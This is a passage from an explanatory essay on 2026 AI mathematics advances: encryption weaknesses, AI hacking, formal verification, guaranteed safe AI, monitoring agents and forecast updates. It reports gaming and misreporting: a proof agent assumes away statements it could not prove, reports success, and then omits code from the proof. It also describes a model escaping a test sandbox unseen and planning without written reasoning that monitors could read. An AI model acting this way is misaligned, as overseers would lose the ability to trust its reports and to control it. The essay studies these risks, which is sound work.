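The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. He would not say which algorithms it affected or whether the attack needed a quantum computer. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and said that people should not worry about their bank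 accounts.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

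No official has named an affected algorithm. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what outsiders have worked out or heard. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was "broken". Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, guessed from the NSA's guidance that ordinary computers might be able to attack such curves. Neither claim is confirmed. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA does not say in the guidance that anyone has weakened the algorithms it lists. Before the companies' statement, Postlethwaite had also suggested better quantum algorithms or better error correction in quantum computers as explanations. Better error correction now looks unlikely, because it would not be a weakness in the mathematics of encryption.

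As Soghoian notes, cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They usually mean that an attack takes fewer steps than it should. The best published attack on P-256 using ordinary computers takes about 2^128 steps. The table shows how long various attacks would take on a hypothetical computer that does a billion billion steps a second. None of the figures covers the secret findings.

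| Steps needed | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 2^128 | 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | 40,000 years |
| 2^90 | 39 years |
| 2^80 | 2 weeks |

An attack that took 2^100 steps would count as a break by cryptographers' definition but would be useless in practice. Two more improvements, each by a factor of about a thousand, would cut its running time to two weeks. The danger could therefore rise suddenly even if the mathematics improved steadily, much as steady progress can look like a jump on a benchmark.

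On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which know most, are hurrying to replace their own encryption. They had planned to finish in several years' time and now aim for the first half of 2027. This is better evidence of a serious problem than the wording of any statement, because the change takes money and effort. Both companies have unusually valuable secrets to protect, though, so their schedule may be stricter than most organisations need.

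### Has mathematics caused the harm so far?

Breaking into software is probably the harmful skill closest to proving theorems, because success at both can be checked. Developers can test whether an attack program gets into its target, so they can train a model to hack in much the same way as they train one to write proofs. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software.

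In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Exploiting a flaw, or turning it into a working attack, used to take scarce expertise, so the jump in this ability alone could make known flaws more dangerous. However, METR's figures for the first half of the year showed a much smaller rise in exploited flaws than in disclosed ones.

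CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reports that on 24 November the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The NCSC found their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

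Cheaper attempts can increase harm even if no attacker becomes more skilful. Suppose an attack works once in a thousand attempts and earns $10,000 when it does, so each attempt is worth $10 on average. The attack loses money if each attempt takes $50 of a person's time, but becomes profitable if an AI agent can do it for $1. The attacker then has a reason to try every target on the internet.

The harm that the NCSC saw therefore came from cheap automation, not mathematical ability. If advanced mathematics had been behind it, we would expect unfamiliar attacks and heavy use of the strongest models. This evidence is less useful for judging the risk of spying, because a government that had broken an encryption system could read recorded messages without leaving any trace on the victim's computers, and would have good reason to keep this secret.

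### What a sudden rise in risk would require

A mathematical advance is dangerous only if an attacker has the equipment to use it. The lattice algorithm needs a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists, and quantum computers are still years away from use outside research laboratories. An attack that ran on ordinary computers could be useful immediately. But if it took a large data centre several weeks to break one key, only governments and a few companies could use it, and they would have to choose their targets carefully. Whitehouse's remark about criminals would fit such an attack, although it would also fit one that is merely well guarded.

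An attack would also need targets that are still unprotected. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already covers about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. A break in the old systems would therefore do less damage now than five years ago. Old industrial equipment and systems that nobody maintains will take longer to protect. The NCSC has kept the end of 2030 as its deadline for the highest-priority systems, which leaves four years in which an attack could come. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade without the years of planning and testing that went into fixing two-digit years in software before 2000. Such an upgrade could itself take important systems out of service.

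Finally, an attacker has to know the method. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that other developers with similar models could find them too. The December warnings may even help those developers, because knowing that a solution exists is a large part of finding it, as in the dispute over Navier–Stokes. This is presumably one reason why the companies withhold their methods and dates. But without a warning, organisations would have had little reason to hurry. An attack is also most dangerous when only the attacker knows about it, because the victims go on trusting the broken system.

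The American government may try to keep such knowledge secret for longer. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff to stop using its AI on problems whose solutions might break encryption. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant findings first. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an Axios report that the companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause and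 said it was not slowing AI.

A pause would make leaks less likely, but it would also stop the companies most willing to report weaknesses from looking for them. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause is therefore most useful if rivals are far behind and defenders use the extra time to replace their encryption.

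The NSA also has mixed incentives, since it both protects American systems and breaks foreign ones. Soghoian asks whether it already knew of these weaknesses and kept them secret in order to use them. Nobody without access to classified information can say. If it did know, AI did not create this danger, but made it much harder for one agency to keep the knowledge to itself.

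## Can better mathematics make AI safer?

An AI that can find weaknesses in encryption may also be able to prove that a program is free of certain faults. Developers could use such proofs to eliminate many of the software flaws that attackers rely on, and to help confine an AI agent to the files it has permission to use. Some researchers hope to go much further and prove that a whole AI system will stay within agreed limits.

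### How to prove that a program works

To prove anything about a program, somebody first has to write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, the specification is that the output must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input. A test can show that the program sorts 3, 1, 2 correctly, but nobody can test every possible list.

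A proof can cover every possible input. Suppose the program builds its output by inserting the numbers one at a time, putting each new number just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. If the list was in order before an insertion, it is still in order afterward, with exactly one number added. The list starts empty, which counts as being in order, so it is in order after the first insertion, after the second, and so on. Lean can check this argument, which works for an input of any length.

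If the specification omits the second part, Lean would accept a proof that a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Careless wording can cause subtler errors. If the second part requires only that every number in the input appears in the output and vice versa, a program could drop the duplicate in 2, 2, 1, return 1, 2, and still meet the specification.

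*Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* (2025) compares finding such proofs to playing chess, because both require searching an enormous number of possibilities. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program meets its specification, so someone has to supply a proof or at least guide the search for one. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the effort of writing these proofs by hand. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, had taken roughly 20 person-years. An operating-system kernel, which is unrelated to Lean's kernel, is the core program that controls a computer's memory, files and running programs.

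### What cheap proofs have changed

In 2026 two researchers at MIT verified another kernel, xv6, in 102 days (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*). They designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and had Claude agents write the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel. The researchers didn't have to read it, but their instructions to the agents were three times as long as their paper. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

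Even if both of them worked full time, this was little more than half a person-year. The comparison with seL4 is imperfect, because the two teams proved different things and the MIT researchers could build on years of other people's tools. But the difference in effort is so large that AI very probably accounts for much of it.

Their main theorem limits what the computer can print on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the computer may print only those words or one of a few listed error messages. This covers a lot, because a fault almost anywhere in the kernel could produce some other output. The theorem would also hold for a computer that never printed anything, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to check that it does print.

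For AI safety, the most interesting part is probably the sandbox, a restricted mode for running unverified programs. A program in the sandbox cannot corrupt the kernel, and it cannot change any file except through access it had when it started. The proof covers every possible program, so people can rely on these limits without understanding the program. An AI could run in a sandbox like this, but it could still print any text, so it could try to persuade the person at the screen to let it out. The proof also doesn't rule out one program reading another's data.

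In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes a larger collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified. Supervising the agents on FrodoKEM, a post-quantum encryption system, took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. This reduced human time by a factor of about 40, or 20 if one includes reviewing the results and preparing the agents' instructions. Philipp offers this single comparison only as an illustration. For most of the collection, including FrodoKEM, the proofs rule out faults such as reading outside the program's memory, but do not establish that the program computes the right thing.

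Agents still fail on many larger projects. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 software projects, each with many linked files, and asked them to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent completed 27, and all the agents failed on the same ten. On the hard projects, agents tried to prove each specification separately instead of building up reusable lemmas. They sometimes avoided a difficult proof by writing a simpler program that met the same specification. This is sensible if the specification covers everything that matters, but if it leaves out speed, for example, the simpler program may be too slow to use. The paper came out in August, before most of the autumn's mathematical results, so newer models may do better.

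### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed extending this approach to powerful AI. People would write down what an AI system must never do, and an AI would build the system and prove that it complies. Tegmark and Omohundro argued that people could rely on the result without trusting the AI that built it, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

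Dalrymple and colleagues turned this into a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system needs a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the outcomes to avoid. It also needs a verifier, which provides a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance per year of a given accident.

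For example, suppose an AI controls the flow of water into a tank that overflows at 10 metres. In the world model, the level rises by at most half a metre a minute and the valve takes at most two minutes to close. The safety specification is that the tank must not overflow. Once a controller orders the valve to close, the level can rise by at most one more metre. A controller that always gives the order at 8.5 metres therefore never lets the level pass 9.5 metres.

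A small verified program, or gatekeeper, can stand between the AI and the valve and close the valve when the level reaches 8.5 metres, whatever the AI commands. The AI therefore doesn't need to be simple enough to verify, and it can still use all its abilities to run the tank below that level.

The largest attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. Ammann writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

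The programme has since become less ambitious in that respect. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose because it expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. It moved the £18 million for that team to tools for modelling and proof. According to the programme's current page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

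ARIA changed its plan because AI had advanced faster than expected, and Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA had also hoped that companies might not release the most dangerous AI openly, but concluded that this hope was wrong. A gatekeeper offers no protection from a model that somebody else runs without one. These reasons had little to do with the mathematics, but the change of plan means there will be less evidence on whether the guarantees work outside software.

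### What can go wrong with a guarantee

A correct proof is of little use if the specification is wrong. Philipp describes a real case from SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. An agent swapped two of the inputs used to derive the encryption keys, and every proof still passed because nobody had specified their order. Philipp's team discovered the mistake only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with standard software.

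Tests caught that mistake, and proofs can catch some others. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, or that the example program violated it. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method cannot find a specification that is too weak, because even the empty-list program satisfies such a specification.

The AI that writes the proofs may also weaken what it is supposed to prove. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some statements, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent left parts of the code out of the proof instead. A person therefore has to keep control of what the AI must prove. This takes a minute for a sorting program, but a specification of "do no serious harm" would be long, and people would disagree about what belongs in it.

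Another difficulty is that no model of the physical world is exact. The valve in the water tank might stick, for example. Engineers can allow for this by replacing certainty with a probability. If the valve fails at most once in 10,000 orders and gets 100 orders a year, the chance of a failure in any year is at most 1 per cent. With a second valve that fails just as rarely and independently, the chance that both fail on the same order is at most one in 100 million, or one in a million per year. But if ice can jam both valves at once, the two-valve figures are far too low. As a further safeguard, Ammann proposes comparing the model's predictions with what happens and raising an alarm when they diverge.

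Guarantees about software can hold up in physical machines. Ammann cites an American military programme in which attackers spent a long time trying to break into vehicles running verified software, including a helicopter with people on board. The verified parts withstood the attacks. But that result concerned only break-ins, which happen through software. Engineers have good models of valves, but nobody has a comparable model of how millions of people would respond to an AI's advice, so the approach is weakest against an AI that does harm by persuading people.

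A large neural network is a precise mathematical object, but nobody knows how to express "this network is honest" as a statement about its billions of parameters. This is another reason such networks are hard to reason about. A gatekeeper avoids the problem by limiting what the network can do, but the gatekeeper must block every action it can't show to be safe, including many useful ones.

Researchers can sometimes use a certificate to show that a network controlling a machine will bring it to a safe state. A marble rolling in a bowl keeps losing energy to friction until it stops, so we know it will come to rest at the bottom without calculating its path. Similarly, an AI can search for a quantity that always falls while a network controls a system such as a power grid, and a simple program can then check that it does. Ammann expects this to work for systems too complicated for people to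 analyse by hand, but somebody must still be able to define the safe state, such as a steady voltage.

### Could a theorem prover solve alignment?

Snider's optimism about the Riemann proof depends on AI doing safety research while it is still fairly harmless. Some safety research is mathematical. A well-known example is *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when an AI would let a person switch it off.

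Suppose an AI wants whatever its user wants but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action with a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it proposes the action first and the user stops it whenever it would be harmful, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The AI therefore does better by leaving the user in control.

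This changes if the user makes mistakes. If the user chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, asking first is worth 6 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. If the user is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, the AI does better by acting without permission.

An AI prover could quickly extend such results, for instance to several users who disagree. But it could not show that the result applies to Claude or GPT-6 Astra. The calculation assumes that the AI has the same goals as the user, which is what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. Finding out what goals a trained model has requires experiments, and these can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

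ARIA funds some mathematical research on AI safety. It lists a project by Vanessa Kosoy on AI safety and learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from its experience. In another project, Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford aims to certify AI agents formally, and Stefano Gogioso is working on faster ways to verify neural networks. Better provers should help with all three.

They would help less with choosing definitions. An AI could prove many theorems about a formal definition of harm that leaves out the kind people most fear, and Lean would accept the proofs. Checking a proof also doesn't show whether a safety method that works on today's models will work on much more capable ones. AI could therefore advance the theory of alignment much faster than the practice.

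### Proofs that nobody understands

Someone who read 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish the 250,000-page prose version of Alpöge's Riemann proof. Even Anthropic's shorter Lean version would fill about 1,500 pages at 50 lines a page.

De Toffoli and Duede deny that arguments like this are proofs. They hold that a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because a reader can in principle work through it alone. A proof also contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and build upon. People who can't follow it have to take its conclusion on trust, and they get no ideas to use elsewhere.

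The point about trust is weaker than the point about ideas. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians already trust one another for results outside their own fields. Anyone with a large enough computer can also run the Lean check, as Rubinstein did, without having to trust Alpöge. They still have to trust the checker, which may have bugs, but human referees also miss errors and, as Yates points out, usually need months to check a major proof.

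For many purposes, knowing that a result is correct is enough. Mathematicians can now rely on the theorems that depended on the Riemann hypothesis, whether or not anyone understands its proof. People who use a verified kernel don't need to understand 1.6 million lines of proof either.

Understanding a proof is still useful when its assumptions stop holding. The xv6 proof makes assumptions about the order in which processors read and write memory, and guarantees nothing on a chip that breaks them. Somebody who understood the proof could tell which parts would fail on such a chip and how to repair them, while Lean can only report that the old proof no longer applies.

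People may also come to understand a proof after a machine has checked it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide, already divides Alpöge's argument into 14 components. According to the guide, nearly all the difficulty lies in one estimate, which limits how far certain sums over the primes can rise across long stretches of numbers. Fairly standard analysis then shows that a zero to the right of the line Riemann predicted would push those sums over the limit, and a known symmetry rules out zeros on the left. Torres reports that Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

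Institutions also have to decide what they will accept. Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, says the institute has not decided whether to award the million-dollar prize (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). Its rules date from before AI could do such work.

### Supervising work that Lean can't check

When AI agents manage computer systems or carry out experiments, no proof checker can certify the result. Developers often use another AI model instead to monitor the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. A harmful plan may show up in that reasoning before the agent acts on it.

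In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that such methods largely worked but relied on features of current models that might not last, such as their reasoning in text. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for the institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote that several of these features were weakening by December, "some faster than we anticipated".

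Researchers used mathematics to measure how much a model can work out without writing anything down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve contest problems this way that would take a strong pupil about 40 minutes. The best model they had tested before could manage only problems that would take about 6 minutes. This does little harm in mathematics, since Lean can check a proof however the model found it. Elsewhere, it means that a model may now form a plan without leaving a written trace, where an earlier model would have had to write out its reasoning. Nobody knows how well minutes of contest mathematics translate into planning, but the increase is nearly sevenfold, so even a loose relationship would probably mean that models can now plan more without writing.

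A monitor can still watch what an agent does. In another of the institute's tests, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor saw only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 was tested with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent excludes runs in which it refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

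A verified sandbox would help here because it would block a forbidden action even if a monitor noticed nothing suspicious. Developers can also ask for more work in a form that a program can check. Philipp did this for timing leaks, in which encryption software reveals a secret key through tiny differences in how long it takes to run. No proof in the project covered these leaks, so the team required the code to pass two timing tests. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both a program and its tests may build the same mistake into both, so at least some of the tests should come from elsewhere.

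Much of the work that matters for safety will still have no such check. If an AI does alignment research, Lean can verify its theorems, but people will have to judge its experiments and conclusions, perhaps with less and less written reasoning to examine.

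## How far should the results move forecasts of powerful AI?

Hardly anyone expected AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, but even a very surprising event can be weak evidence about what will happen next. How much the proof should change forecasts of powerful AI depends on how much more likely it was if powerful AI is close than if it is far off.

### How forecasters did on mathematics

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people, about half superforecasters and the rest experts, made forecasts about threats to humanity and many nearer-term events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance. Two companies' models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

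Forecasts about harder mathematics were also too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like those in the Millennium Prize set was about 2054. Todd himself gave a 7 per cent chance that it would happen by December 2027.

The best-documented forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work at AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, though a quarter of the experts gave more than 81 per cent and another quarter less than 30. For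 2030, the medians were 20.4 per cent among experts and 20.5 per cent among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

The 2030 forecasts were better than they look, because the question set a strict test. A problem counted as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute recognised the solution, and its rules require at least two years to pass after publication, so a proof had to appear by the end of 2028. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, read those rules and put the chance for 2027 at only 2 per cent. He gave 40 per cent for 2030, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving such a problem. A rival company solved one a few months after that year and a half had passed.

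Forecasters still underestimated the speed of AI progress after the Navier–Stokes proof showed what AI could do. Williams reports that LEAP's superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026, and that Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In about November 2025, the median date for the hypothesis among 21 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was December 2059, according to a list beside isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*. Mowshowitz shows a Metaculus forecast that was in the 2040s in July 2026 and had reached 2035 just before the proof. Many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so Mowshowitz assumes their real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

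Claude did no better. It put the chance of a proof within a 40-day period at 0.05 per cent and wrote that any estimate above 0.5 per cent would be badly miscalibrated. It later wrote that its biggest mistake was not considering that somebody might be asking because the proof already existed.

Forecasters underestimated some measures of AI progress but not others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was 88 per cent, while the best score was 81 per cent. Todd points out that most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. But they underestimated the AI companies' revenue, which proof checkers cannot raise. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of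 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The underestimates therefore extended beyond mathematics, although they were largest there.

### Were the people who worry about AI more accurate?

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave AI winning Olympiad gold almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was also higher, at 3 per cent compared with 0.38 per cent. These figures alone don't show that people who see AI as dangerous also understand its progress better.

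The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked this in 2025, once many of the short-term questions had answers. It found no clear relation between how accurate participants had been and how likely they thought extinction was. The check covered subjects from climate technology to AI, so it doesn't isolate mathematics. Comparing only two groups on the one question about gold can't show whether there is a relation either, and both groups had thought gold unlikely.

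It also does not follow that the superforecasters' longer-term forecasts are sound. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* puts their median probability that artificial general intelligence would exist at 1 per cent by 2030 and 20.5 per cent by 2050. The question would resolve when Nick Bostrom affirmed that such AI existed. The forecasters were badly wrong about a related question. Their forecasts are also four years old, and they might give very different ones today.

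### The bet on Olympiad gold

One pair of forecasters did say beforehand what a mathematical success would mean. In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how suddenly AI would become powerful. They looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, chosen by a stated rule, in one of those contests.

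Some readers thought both were too low. One gave 30 per cent, and another thought most people working in deep learning would give more than 16 per cent. A play-money prediction market on the question stood at 58 per cent until a reader bet it down to 40. After the results of July 2025, the market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

Christiano had agreed that Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit" for winning. A bit is a factor of two, and Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 per cent and Yudkowsky had given it 84. One reader objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be far too much when neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano largely agreed.

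In the post, Christiano gave a 25 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He said an Olympiad gold would raise this to "40% or something like that", and would raise his estimate for a hard takeoff, a very sudden rise to powerful AI, from 30 to 50 per cent.

Christiano said that if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, the update would be in the same direction but "somewhat more limited". The models won gold only in 2025, and neither solved the sixth problem, so by Christiano's terms the result of the bet justified a smaller update than a move from 25 to 40 per cent.

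Christiano also argued that a gold medal would be weak evidence about how fast AI would progress in crowded fields where companies already spend heavily, because few people had invested in theorem proving. He added that the bet would not test anyone's skill at extrapolating trends, since there was hardly any trend to go on. The first argument has weakened since 2022, because AI companies now invest a great deal in mathematics.

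### What a Bayes factor of two means

A Bayes factor is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. To update a probability, you convert it to odds and multiply by the Bayes factor. A chance of 25 per cent is odds of 1 to 3, since the event happens once for every three times it doesn't. A chance of 40 per cent is odds of 2 to 3. Christiano's update from 25 to 40 per cent doubled the odds, so he was treating gold as evidence with a Bayes factor of 2.

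Imagine 1,000 possible futures as seen from 2022, with transformative AI arriving by 2040 in 250 of them. Suppose an AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 in 32 of those 250 (12.8 per cent) and in 48 of the other 750 (6.4 per cent), making gold twice as common in the first group. The total is 80 futures, which matches Christiano's 8 per cent. Once an AI has won gold, only those 80 futures are left, and transformative AI arrives by 2040 in 32 of them, or 40 per cent.

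If no AI had won, 920 futures would be left, with transformative AI in 218 of them, so the chance would have dropped only from 25 to about 24 per cent. An unlikely success can change a forecast much more than an expected failure does.

How surprising a result is does not determine how far it should move a forecast. If gold had been ten times rarer in both groups, an AI's success would have been far more surprising, but the answer would still be 40 per cent. So the fact that forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in 2035 does not by itself make powerful AI more likely, because they may have been wrong only about mathematics.

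### How strong is the evidence from 2026?

To apply the method to the proofs of 2026, we have to estimate how much more likely such proofs are if powerful AI arrives soon than if it doesn't. This depends mostly on whether mathematical ability carries over to other work. Someone who thinks it carries over very little might put the chance of a Riemann proof by the end of 2026 at 3 per cent if powerful AI arrives soon and 2 per cent otherwise. The Bayes factor is then 1.5, which raises a 25 per cent chance of powerful AI arriving soon to 33 per cent. Someone who thinks the ability carries over almost completely might say 6 per cent and 1 per cent, giving a factor of 6 and raising the 25 per cent to 67.

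Both people would have been about equally surprised by the proof. They disagree only about how mathematics relates to everything else. The experiments with small models found modest transfer, and the largest models show large gains in several checkable subjects at once. A factor of about 2 seems reasonable, though nobody has measured it.

It would be a serious mistake to apply such a factor again for every theorem. Ten results with a factor of 2 each would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise a probability of 25 per cent to 99.7 per cent. Once a model has disproved the unit distance conjecture and solved Navier–Stokes, another great theorem is less surprising whether or not powerful AI is near, so it should change the forecast less.

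The same problem arises when we combine the proofs with METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Suppose each finding alone would double the odds that powerful AI is close. If the findings are independent, the odds rise from 1:3 to 2:3 (40 per cent) and then to 4:3 (57 per cent). They are independent if, once we knew whether powerful AI was close, learning one finding would not change how likely we thought the other was. If the second finding only repeats information in the first, the probability stays at 40 per cent. If they partly overlap, it falls between 40 and 57 per cent.

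| Factor that the second finding adds | Chance after both findings |
|---|---|
| 1 (complete overlap) | 40% |
| 1.25 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 2 (independent) | 57% |

The two findings clearly overlap. Better base models and more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks would make scores rise faster and let AI prove harder theorems, even if AI were doing little of the research. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) notes that most of the tests behind METR's estimate have clear goals and checkable results. Anthropic's score on them had been rising by about 15 points a year and then rose by about 29. Lean proofs are checkable too, so both findings come largely from the kind of work where AI is strongest.

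The mathematical results overlap only partly with the other evidence. An open problem has no known answer to check against, and the Riemann proof took a mathematician and a model weeks of work, which a benchmark of shorter tasks can't measure. METR also looked at staff numbers, computing and interviews, and theorems provide no information about those. OpenAI proved far more theorems than Anthropic but showed less sign of a speed-up in research. An extra factor of 1.25 to 1.5 would give a combined chance of 45 to 50 per cent.

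These figures illustrate the method and are not a forecast. The starting figure of 25 per cent was one person's 2022 estimate for 2040. For someone who had already moved to 90 per cent, a factor of 2 would raise the probability only to about 95 per cent.

### The AI Futures Project's update

The forecast that changed most in November came from the AI Futures Project, the research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* describes an earlier revision that put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence nearer 2034. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate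 to about 75 per cent.

In April the group's forecasts moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. Their reasons concerned software. The length of coding task that models could complete was doubling about every four months, faster than they had estimated, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo.

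By August an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture and Claude had found new attacks on ciphers. Yet Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter. Their favourite new method extrapolated how much AI speeds up software engineers.

The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

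The second milestone is AI that beats top human experts at nearly all tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work. The authors give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that this will happen before 2028.

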